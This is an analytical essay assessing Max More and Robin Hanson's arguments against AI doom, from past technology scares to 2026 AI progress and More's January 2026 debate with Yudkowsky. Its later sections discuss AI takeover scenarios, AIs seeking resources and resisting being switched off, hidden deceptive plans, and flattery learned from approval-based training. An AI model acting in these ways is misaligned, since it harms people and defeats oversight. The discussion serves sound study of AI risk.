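In April 2024, More wrote at length about population forecasts in *Limits of Limits to Growth*. It begins with Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows faster than the food supply until famine, war or disease cuts it back. The world's population has since grown from about a billion to more than eight billion, and people eat better.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich revived the fear in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which sold more than three million copies. The Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom* quotes its opening claim that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" in the 1970s and 1980s. Smithsonian Magazine points out that Ehrlich got "the feel of overpopulation" from a taxi ride through crowded streets in Delhi in 1966, when the city had 2.8 million people and Paris had about 8 million.

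Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted. In *Ehrlich's anti-human legacy*, the science writer Matt Ridley reports that large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. The comparison slightly overstates the progress since Ehrlich's book, because most of the 1960s deaths came from the famine that Mao's government caused in China before the book was published.

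High-yield wheat and rice, fertiliser and irrigation prevented much of the hunger that Ehrlich expected. Birth rates fell too. More noted in *USA Life Expectancy Hits New High* (July 2024) that world fertility peaked at 4.96 children per woman in 1968, the year Ehrlich's book came out. Britain took 95 years to go from more than six children per woman to fewer than three, but China took only 11.

The alarm about overpopulation itself did great damage. India's government sterilised about eight million people between 1975 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force. China limited most urban couples to one child from 1980 until 2015. These policies are the strongest evidence for More's view that predictions of doom do harm even when they turn out to be wrong.

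Luck may have helped, though. One reader of the economics blog Noahpinion, drawing on Charles Mann's book *The Wizard and the Prophet*, argued that Norman Borlaug's high-yield wheat was far from certain to work and depended on the plant's unusual genetics. According to Spiked's *Paul Ehrlich was catastrophically wrong* (2026), Ridley himself readily concedes that innovation often arrives just in time.

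More also attacks *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book based on a computer model of the world economy in which growth ended in collapse before 2100. Dennis Meadows, a co-author, estimated that the world would run out of aluminium in 49 years, by 2021. Aluminium has since become more affordable. When a team at Sussex University ran the model from 1850 to 1900, it produced collapses that had never happened. Two mathematicians found that changing three of the model's parameters by 10 per cent in 1975 averted the predicted population collapse.

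A reader complained that More had neglected the book's steady-state scenario, which avoids catastrophe. More does discuss such scenarios, but objects that they require worldwide coercion and keep most people poor. The main forecast extends decades into the future, so the missed dates for particular metals don't quite refute it, and the faults in the model are better evidence against it.

### Recombinant DNA

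In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that moved genes between organisms. They feared that common gut bacteria might acquire antibiotic-resistance genes or genes from tumour-causing viruses, and then spread. Scientists largely complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the danger. The National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976.

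Researchers then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA in the bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing their rules within three years. A company made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. No known epidemic has come from this kind of work.

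The alarm was largely false, as More and Hanson would expect, but the pause lasted about seven months and did not stop the field. That pause is much closer to what the pause letter's signatories asked for than the restrictions on nuclear power are. It worked well partly because the researchers knew which experiments could settle the question. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a superhuman AI would be safe.

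Hanson's other biological example, human genetic engineering, is less clear, because the public has accepted part of the technology. Most countries with laws on the subject forbid changes that children would inherit, and a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for making the first gene-edited babies. But doctors now treat patients with gene therapies, including one for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills infants.

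### Warnings that came true

In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) lists asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) among inventions whose makers meant to help humanity. Few people listened to critics at first because the benefits seemed so large and the harms were easy to dispute.

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The United States began removing the lead only in the 1970s. The average American's blood lead level then fell by 78 per cent in little more than a decade. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

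A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that the sharp dust from asbestos was harmful. Britain regulated the dust in 1931 and banned the last types of asbestos in 1999. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to workplace exposure to asbestos.

Governments acted faster on CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. Scientists expect the ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

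The libertarian magazine Reason opposed the pause letter, arguing that humans are terrible at foresight, "especially apocalyptic foresight". The history of lead suggests that humans are also bad at predicting safety. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, a confident forecast that it will do no great harm also deserves little trust.

### Choosing the reference class

AI doom belongs to several reference classes, or sets of similar past cases, and they give very different answers.

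| Past cases | Record | What it suggests about AI doom |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the world is about to end | None came true | Almost no risk |
| Popular scares about inventions | Most were false | Almost no risk |
| The seven main cases above | Three warnings were right, but none of the harms threatened human survival | Serious harm is quite likely, extinction is not |
| Animals that met far more intelligent competitors | Many species died out | High risk |

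More's list of failed prophecies belongs in the first row. *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*, a letter in an AI newsletter, makes the comparison in the second row, citing old fears that lifts cause brain fever and that recorded sound harms babies. One of Hanson's readers made the comparison in the last row, replying that humans have eliminated many less intelligent species. All of these comparisons are partly right, so choosing one requires an argument about what AI is like, and people who disagree about AI doom already disagree about that.

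The third row shows another difficulty, the choice of cases. Three of the seven warnings were right, or 43 per cent, but these are famous cases, and a different selection could give almost any percentage. A fair count would need a list of warnings compiled without knowing how they turned out.

The example of Malthus can also be used against people who argue from the historical record. More notes that Malthus based his law on a survey of pre-industrial history. Malthus wrote that people had "no reason to expect" the law to change, while industry was changing it. He was wrong because he trusted a long record just as it stopped being a guide. Someone who says that humanity has always survived its inventions could be making the same mistake. Hanson partly avoids this mistake, because his theory of growth modes predicts that the old pattern will break, though he still expects the gains to be widely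 spread.

### Laplace's rule

Suppose someone accepts that AI doom belongs with ten earlier scares, none of which ended in extinction. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for such cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no extinctions in ten scares, this gives a 1 in 12 chance of extinction, or about 8 per cent. That is more than ten times the probability Hanson gives to foom, and far too high to ignore when everyone's life is at stake. It would take 99 scares without an extinction to bring the figure below 1 per cent.

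The 8 per cent figure deserves little weight, because the result of either calculation depends much more on the starting point than on the ten scares. The rule treats every possible probability as equally likely at the start, so it puts the chance of extinction at one half before the first scare. Someone who began as if they had already seen 1,000 scares and one extinction would start at about 1 in 1,000, and ten more harmless scares would lower this only to about 1 in 1,010.

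People can also manipulate the result by choosing how many past scares to list. Adding 990 old fears about lifts, novels and bicycles would lower Laplace's figure from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 1,000 without teaching anyone anything about AI. Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and he added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more certain than the count of past sunrises allows. Knowing how AI systems work could likewise justify an estimate much lower or much higher than the rule gives.

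### Survivorship

Another problem with counting past extinctions is that nobody would be alive to record one. Imagine 1,000 planets where every major technology is safe, and 1,000 where each has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. After ten technologies, there are still historians on all the safe planets and on about 349 of the dangerous ones. They all find the same record of ten scares and no extinction.

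If a historian knows that both kinds of planet are equally common, being alive is some evidence that their planet is safe, since about 74 per cent of the surviving planets are safe ones. But if technology is equally dangerous on every planet, all historians find a clean record whether the danger is large or small. Philosophers disagree about how much survival should count as evidence in that case. In 2010 Anders Sandberg, Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković studied this effect and called it an "anthropic shadow".

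Smaller disasters leave survivors, so this problem affects them much less. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed a tenth or a half of humanity, but none has. This is good evidence for More and Hanson's argument, unless AI would either do limited harm or kill everyone.

The historical record also shows near misses. Nielsen credits the Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov with each preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange. He also recalls that American physicists calculated in 1946 that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1954 they tested a bomb they expected to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Nielsen is glad they were wrong about the lithium rather than the atmosphere.

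Hanson himself wrote in Quillette that people have benefited from change so far but may just have been lucky, and that a proposal to stop or control all change might be worth considering. He argued that AI isn't the fundamental problem, since the same worry applies to any lasting technical and social change. That is a fair defense of AI, but it doesn't address whether the good results so far were luck.

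### What a false alarm proves

Past technology scares are a reason to put less trust in a warning made without a supporting argument, but they don't refute an argument whose steps people can check for themselves. Similarly, a smoke alarm that has gone off ten times because of burnt toast gives its owner less reason to run out of the house the eleventh time, but the alarm's record no longer matters if a neighbour points to flames in the kitchen window.

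Scott Alexander similarly argues on Astral Codex Ten that people's mistaken fear of coffee proves only that such fears can be wrong, which few people doubted. At most, he says, it reminds readers of other failed predictions they already know about. NeuroLogica Blog's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) says Ehrlich's record justifies scepticism but doesn't make his newer warnings wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds the number of predicted technological apocalypses suspicious, but says people should evaluate the reasoning behind each separately.

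Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, who kept insisting that he had only got the dates wrong. It demands the latest date by which Yudkowsky would admit a mistake. It is reasonable to ask this of any forecaster, but Yudkowsky's main claim is about what will happen if somebody builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, so the years before anyone builds one don't test it. He could still say which results from weaker systems would change his mind.

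More's demand for strong evidence is also reasonable, though such evidence may be unusually hard to get. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives three reasons. If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And those who think of a plausible route have good reason not to publish it. These difficulties would exist even if the danger were imaginary, so they explain why evidence is scarce but are not evidence of danger themselves.

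More's 2024 essay on *The Limits to Growth* is a full answer to a warning. Besides saying that earlier prophets had failed, he collected criticism of the model's assumptions, its sensitivity to small changes and its failure on past data. He and Hanson attempt something similar for AI in their lists of conditions for doom, which are better arguments against AI doom than the history of failed prophecies.

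### The costs that nobody counts

The veterans' best historical argument is that caution can also cause harm. A reactor meltdown is widely reported, but nobody can identify the people who died because a coal plant ran in a reactor's place. Officials therefore get much more blame for allowing a harmful technology than for blocking a beneficial one. Max More adds that imaginary crises distract people from real ones, such as the roughly 15 million deaths a year that he attributes to easily curable diseases.

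Claims about these harms also need checking. More writes that Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* "caused massive death" by leading to a ban on the insecticide DDT. The 1972 American ban mainly stopped the use of DDT on domestic crops. It still allowed exports and public health uses, and mosquitoes were already becoming resistant to it.

Even where restricting a technology did real harm, that harm doesn't make AI doom less likely. It is one of the drawbacks of waiting, and it varies enormously with the kind of restriction. The pause on recombinant DNA had a limited scope, a meeting to decide what came next, and rules that officials relaxed as evidence came in, while nuclear power faced decades of growing costs and delays. Anyone who predicts that a pause on AI would turn out like the restrictions on nuclear power has to explain why it would not end as the recombinant DNA pause did, and supporters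 of an AI pause have to say what evidence would end it.

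## More's case that progress will be slowed, 2025, and the record since

Max More also argues that even if AI becomes much more intelligent than people, it will take years or decades to change the world, because companies, governments and individuals adapt slowly. If he is right, people will have time to notice and correct problems, so a pause would achieve less. Several of the forecasts he and Robin Hanson made about what AI would be able to do are now out of date.

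### The surge

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the old rules would stop applying soon afterwards, perhaps within days. He called this the Singularity. More replied in 1998 that people, institutions and economies don't change that abruptly, and that he expected a surge instead.

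Four years later, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More counted the surge as one of three kinds of singularity. The others were a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything useful, and a runaway AI that leaves humans behind. In a surge, change is very fast but continuous, and people stop ageing and become far more intelligent in stages, some sooner than others. More considered a surge likely but not inevitable and dated it between 2020 and 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

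More was cautious because practice lags behind technology. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s, when companies reorganised their work around them. Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the long-term trend, and he compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river. He expected scientists to understand the brain well enough to recreate its powers by 2029.

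More also thought it fairly likely that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence emerged. He thought superintelligence was more likely to grow out of computer networks, or closer links between people and computers, than out of a single AI. So far he looks wrong on both points. Lifespans have changed little since 2002, and the most capable systems are models that companies train in data centres.

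### The brakes

More returned to the argument in two essays on his Substack, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* (22 June 2025) and *The Non-Singular Singularity* (24 August 2025). The June essay is about four kinds of brake.

Economics slows progress because companies have equipment, software and habits that still work, and cannot replace them all at once. Electrification is the classic example. Thomas Edison opened his first American power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until around 1920. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

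More's example of how organisations slow progress is software that pools what a company knows about its customers. It works only if salespeople share their best leads, and they won't if they expect a colleague to take the sale. Better software won't get them to share until the company changes how it pays and manages them.

Regulation is one social brake. Rules differ between countries, so a product that is legal in one may wait years for approval in another. The psychological brake is that many people distrust new technology and dislike changing their habits.

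More had argued in 1998 that even a superintelligence would need money, equipment and people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. This is convincing for factories and medicine. For example, a more intelligent designer can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. The argument is less convincing for software, because a company can update millions of computers overnight.

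The brakes also delay change without preventing it, as the history of electricity shows. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports More's view that adoption often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If 1 per cent of firms use a technology and the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year, half of all firms will use it in less than seven years and 99 per cent in about thirteen. For the first few years, this curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth.

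Prisco met More through the Extropian list in the late 1990s. Prisco used to find the list's timelines too optimistic, but recent progress in AI has made him much more hopeful. More, meanwhile, has grown more cautious about the short term and doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence or cure ageing soon.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

More also questions whether a human-level AI would quickly make itself superintelligent. He argued in 1998 that cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, had not managed to make anyone much smarter. An AI might think faster than one person, but a large community of researchers can divide up the thinking. The AI would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

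The obvious reply is that scientists can't rewrite or copy a brain, whereas a company can retrain an AI and run thousands of copies. Whether that leads to runaway growth depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. A simple model is:

rate of improvement = a × W^p

W is the AI's capability, a is a constant, and p measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. Suppose the first doubling of W takes a year.

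| p | Later doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Each takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before | 75 years |
| 1 | Each takes a year | 10 years |
| 2 | Each takes half as long as the one before | Just under 2 years |

Kurzweil's basic model in the 2002 exchange has p equal to 1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. If p is above 1, W becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense, though something in the real world would stop the growth first. *Singularity Analysis*, an early reply to More, similarly describes an AI that uses each gain in intelligence to improve its own code and stalls if the resulting gains get too small.

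The philosopher David Thorstad thinks they will get smaller. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument cites an estimate that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, because researchers had already found the easy improvements. This is weaker evidence for More than it appears. If chips doubled in power every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, and each needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If each doubling of AI capability also doubled the research AIs could do, the supply of research would grow much faster than the amount needed.

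Thorstad's other argument, about bottlenecks, is better. AI progress needs computing power, data storage and many other things, and the slowest of them to improve can hold back the rest. If a company's AIs can think of a thousand experiments a day but it has only enough chips to run ten, more thinking helps only by improving the choice of which ten to run.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the opposite case, estimating that the total intellectual work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. Even at half the pace of improvement, it argues, AIs could come to contribute more to technology than all human researchers combined. In 1998, More expected millions of fast, cooperating AIs to bring impressively quick progress, but no sudden break.

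### Three ideas in one word

In the August essay, More separates three ideas that people often confuse when they talk about the singularity. Accelerating change means that technology improves at a growing rate. An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which AIs build better AIs. A prediction horizon is a point beyond which people can't foresee what will happen. Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction in 2007.

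None of the three requires the others. New medicines and machines could arrive faster every decade without any AI improving itself. An intelligence explosion could happen inside one company while the rest of the economy grew at its usual rate. The future could become unpredictable for political reasons. More asks whether people can have accelerating change without the other two, which is close to what many supporters of a pause want.

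One reader doubted in the comments that change was accelerating at all. He pointed out that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. He added that growth since 1950 was faster in the earlier of any two consecutive periods of equal length. That isn't true, because productivity grew faster from 1995 to 2005 than in the decade before, when companies were still learning to use computers. But he was right about the longer trend. Someone, apparently More, agreed in an unsigned reply that there was no trend towards faster economic growth and said there was "no sign" yet that AI had changed this.

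### Forecasts about what AI can do

Hanson's forecasts have been the most cautious. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, June 1998), he estimated that very fast economic growth might begin in about 150 years. That is close to the date he later gave for human-level AI, and a century later than the date he estimated from past growth modes and sent to the Extropian list the same month.

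Soon after GPT-3's release, a magazine asked several people when a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain. Hanson gave a median estimate of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* He was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't happen within thirty years and offered to bet on it. In 1983, impressive demonstrations had convinced him that human-level machines must be near, so he left graduate school and worked on AI for nine years. He had since concluded that such demonstrations come along every decade, and that people are bad at judging how much remains to be done. In 2023 he still thought AIs were decades away from replacing people in most job tasks.

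More went further in his debate with Yudkowsky in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he said language models were reaching the limits of scaling, were running out of good training data, and had not done anything truly novel.

The remark about novelty was out of date before the year ended. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Claude and Levent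 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for more than a century and a half, so the proof can't be a rearrangement of something they already knew. More could point out that a human expert chose the direction, but if the proof isn't novel, hardly any human mathematics is.

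Several leading researchers share More's doubts about scaling. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, who said before leaving Meta that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling language models, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". They may be right that larger models alone are not enough. But a limit to scaling does not slow progress if AI companies find other ways to improve their models, and in 2026 progress sped up.

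METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, one would expect a technology reaching its limits to improve more slowly.

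Others besides More were surprised. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, then changed his mind. FutureSearch tracks when forecasters expect AI with general human abilities. Several of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

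Nobody can have disproved Hanson's date of 2150 yet, but evidence can count heavily against a forecast long before its date. Suppose "pretty sure" means that he gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years, and that the results of 2026 were twenty times as likely if it was coming that soon as if it was not. Someone who started with his 10 per cent should then raise it to about 69 per cent. Hanson might choose a different ratio, but it would have to be below nine to keep the chance under half.

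One of his supporting arguments has also weakened. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised if any researcher with broad experience of AI said the field was almost there. Some very experienced researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, now think superintelligence may be close.

His forecast about job tasks is still open. "Decades" means at least twenty years, so the forecast runs until 2043 or later, and a system that can do a task on a test has not yet replaced the people who do it at work. In 2019 Hanson proposed measuring this replacement by tracking the automation of American jobs. As a second measure, he later compared what the world spends on human workers, machines, computers and AI, and said people should start to worry about AI displacing them once AI's share became high.

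That second measure may give a late warning. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so AI companies could earn a combined $1 trillion and still receive less than 1 per cent of it. Hanson himself expects competition among copies of an AI to push its price down almost to the cost of running it. If an AI does work for $1.05 an hour that used to cost $30, its income is only 3.5 per cent of the wages it has replaced.

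### AI research by AI

METR thinks most of the speed-up at Anthropic probably came from AI helping with the research. That would mean AIs are already helping to improve their successors, which bears directly on the step More questioned.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a part of research that seems to depend on judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a roughly tenfold rise by October 2026, so the best models at the start were only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

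More saw no reason why human-level AIs should be better than human scientists at improving intelligence. *TasteVal* gives a reason, at least for choosing experiments. It also shows that although an AI still has to wait for its experiments, as More said, it can get around this bottleneck by learning more from each one.

The effect on research as a whole is harder to measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI multiplied their coding speed. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though employees probably overestimate the speedup. The same post cites a private estimate of 1.7 for all the labour in AI research.

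More's brakes could explain the difference. If coding takes up 55 per cent of researchers' time, making it four times as fast makes their work overall only 1.7 times as fast. Even instant coding would only raise this to 2.2, because the other 45 per cent would take as long as before. But that limit holds only while AI can't help with the other work, and *TasteVal* suggests that it increasingly can.

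None of this is the overnight transformation that Vinge imagined. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, that is consistent with both a surge and the early part of an intelligence explosion. One doubling of speed isn't enough to tell whether the next will take more or less time.

### Adoption, productivity and growth

The obstacles to progress should be easiest to see in the wider economy. Individuals have adopted AI extremely quickly. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release. Companies were slower, and in mid-2025 a US Census Bureau survey found that only about 9 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. A person can try a chatbot in a minute without anyone's permission, but a firm that relies on one may have to change its contracts, records and jobs.

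Economic growth had not changed much by then either. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at a little over 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, below the average for the two decades before the pandemic. At that rate output takes more than twenty years to double, longer than the fifteen years Hanson uses for the present economy.

These figures fit More's argument but don't prove it, since they come from before the large advances of 2026 and would look much the same if AI were powerful but narrow. Suppose AI makes a tenth of all work ten times as fast, and people still want the same mix of goods and services. Total output rises by only about 10 per cent. If the change takes ten years, annual growth rises by less than one percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed in growth statistics. If AI did the same for half of all work, output would rise by 82 per cent, or about 6 per cent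 a year, which would be clearly visible.

More's claim about the speed of economic change could therefore still be right, even though his claims about capability failed. Developments in mathematics and AI research don't show how quickly hospitals, builders or governments will change. Computers took decades to affect productivity, and four years of chatbots is too short a time to tell whether AI will be quicker.

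Slow adoption is a weaker argument against a pause than it seems, because the obstacles to adoption have the least effect inside AI companies. Their employees are eager to use AI, work mostly on computers, and can try a new model long before customers or regulators see it. During the Extropian list's debate about Vinge's ideas, Finney (1998) imagined a "social shear", in which laboratories produce new ideas far faster than society can absorb them, and some people push ahead while others hang back. Hanson replied that this was nothing new, since people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice.

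The obstacles More describes might also slow an AI that was trying to take over. It would need equipment and human help, and it could not build factories overnight. But it could use computers that were already running, and it would not have to persuade salespeople to share their leads. A pause on training would affect the laboratories, where these obstacles are weakest, while slow adoption mostly delays customers' use of AI.

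## The January 2026 debate with Yudkowsky

On 9 January 2026, Max More put his case to Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online discussion that also included Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. The subject had shifted from a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide ban in a bestseller published the previous September, and tens of thousands of people had since signed a statement asking for a prohibition.

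### The book and the October statement

A few years earlier Yudkowsky had seemed to give up. On 1 April 2022, supposedly as a joke, he announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, the institute's president, published on 16 September 2025, is more of an appeal and argues that people can still choose not to build it.

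The title doesn't specify it, but Yudkowsky and Soares mean a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding. With these methods, an automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system does well in training. Engineers do not write the AI's goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will pursue once it is far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to pursue something that people would not survive.

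Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this claim in *Book Review*, but would put "probably" before "dies". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* demands extraordinary evidence and finds only thought experiments and unexamined premises. More made a similar complaint in January. He found the book compelling as storytelling but thought its scenarios had a preset conclusion. That is a fair criticism of the scenarios, since a story can show at most that something could happen, but the general argument about training does not depend on any particular story.

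On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month, according to the institute's newsletter. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and until the public clearly supports it. They include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

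The institute also published an American poll, which Hardin (2026) summarises in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because people who don't support unregulated development may still accept a regulated race.

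Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But it has no end date, and developers would have to satisfy both conditions before they could start. More's proactionary principle instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology.

### The event and the two accounts of it

Humanity+ held the discussion on Zoom, without a moderator. In her invitation in *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) complained that the public debate had shrunk to a choice between total prohibition and unquestioned acceleration. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, introduced the event. Several people gave short commentaries before the main discussion, including Ray Kurzweil, whom Vita-More interviewed, and Nell Watson, who works on AI ethics.

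The two fullest written accounts, by Stellar Moments and by Giulio Prisco in Mindplex, agree on the main arguments, though Prisco often leaves out who made them. Stellar Moments reports Voss's view that consciousness is the most important issue in AI but not a scientific one, because no test for it exists. Prisco reports Kurzweil's prediction that people will come to treat AIs as conscious whether or not anyone proves that they are. The accounts differ on what was said about the origin of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Yudkowsky claims to have invented it in one account, while in the other he and Sandberg each say they may have.

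### Systems whose workings nobody can read

More asked Yudkowsky whether his prediction applied only to transformers and current training methods or to any superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that any "black box", a system whose makers cannot see how it reaches its results, would lead to much the same problems. The safer alternative would be a "white box", which people design from scratch and understand throughout. He would want extremely different technology before he even began to reconsider the odds.

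Interpretability researchers look inside a network for the parts that correspond to particular ideas or plans. Yudkowsky compared this to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is cleverer than you and getting more so. You might see each move coming and still lose. But you might also see enough to stop playing, which is what most people want interpretability for. A company that could reliably detect an AI's plan to deceive it would not need to beat the AI, provided it looked early enough and was willing to switch off a profitable product.

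Some participants hoped that language models could help build a more transparent successor. Yudkowsky's original plan for "Friendly AI" was a clean design of this kind, but he said that watching how people handled black boxes had made him much more pessimistic about transparent systems too. He called current safety work a "complete clown show" and would not trust the people now in the field to align even a transparent system.

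Prisco was not persuaded. He thinks any sufficiently complex system is a black box to some degree, including people, since even an old friend can surprise you. But people predict one another fairly well because they have the same kind of brain and a long shared history. They have also learned not to rely too much on these predictions. Constitutions limit what a president can do partly because nobody can read a president's mind, and a superintelligence might be much harder to limit.

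### One goal or a thousand

More did not see why many AIs, with different starting points, training and pressures, would all turn against humans. He asked why they would not make trade-offs, or "satisfice" (settle for a good enough result). Vita-More makes a related complaint on her Human+ AI Project page, writing that the paperclip maximiser assumes rigid goals and leaves out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

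Yudkowsky replied that something with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", will look the same from your perspective as something with one objective. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things but won't give you a billion dollars.

It matters whether even one of an AI's goals concerns people. Suppose an AI divides the Sun's energy equally among a thousand goals, and one of them is that people live well. People would then get a thousandth of the Sun's output, about two million times as much as now reaches the Earth. If none of the goals concerns people, they get nothing, and adding a thousand more such goals would not help. Gates is a good example of both cases. He has given away tens of billions of dollars, much of it to protect the health of strangers, because one of the things he wants is for them to be healthy.

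So the question is whether training gives AIs at least some real concern for people. More also complained that day that AI systems had become steadily more flattering, telling users how brilliant their questions were. Sandberg advised instructing them not to. Companies train models partly on what users approve of, and the resulting systems seek approval, which is close to being helpful but not the same. Yudkowsky fears this kind of slightly wrong result in a system that nobody can correct any more.

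Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more computers and energy and without someone who can switch you off, so different AIs could all seek these things without sharing a final goal or a hatred of humans. Satisficing helps only if the AI also accepts some uncertainty about whether it has succeeded. An AI whose goal is to have a hundred paperclips, and which already has them, might still take over the factory to be surer of keeping them. One that stops when it is 95 per cent sure would leave the factory alone. More's question is therefore a good one, but somebody has to deliberately build AIs that stop in this way, and nobody knows how to check that they have.

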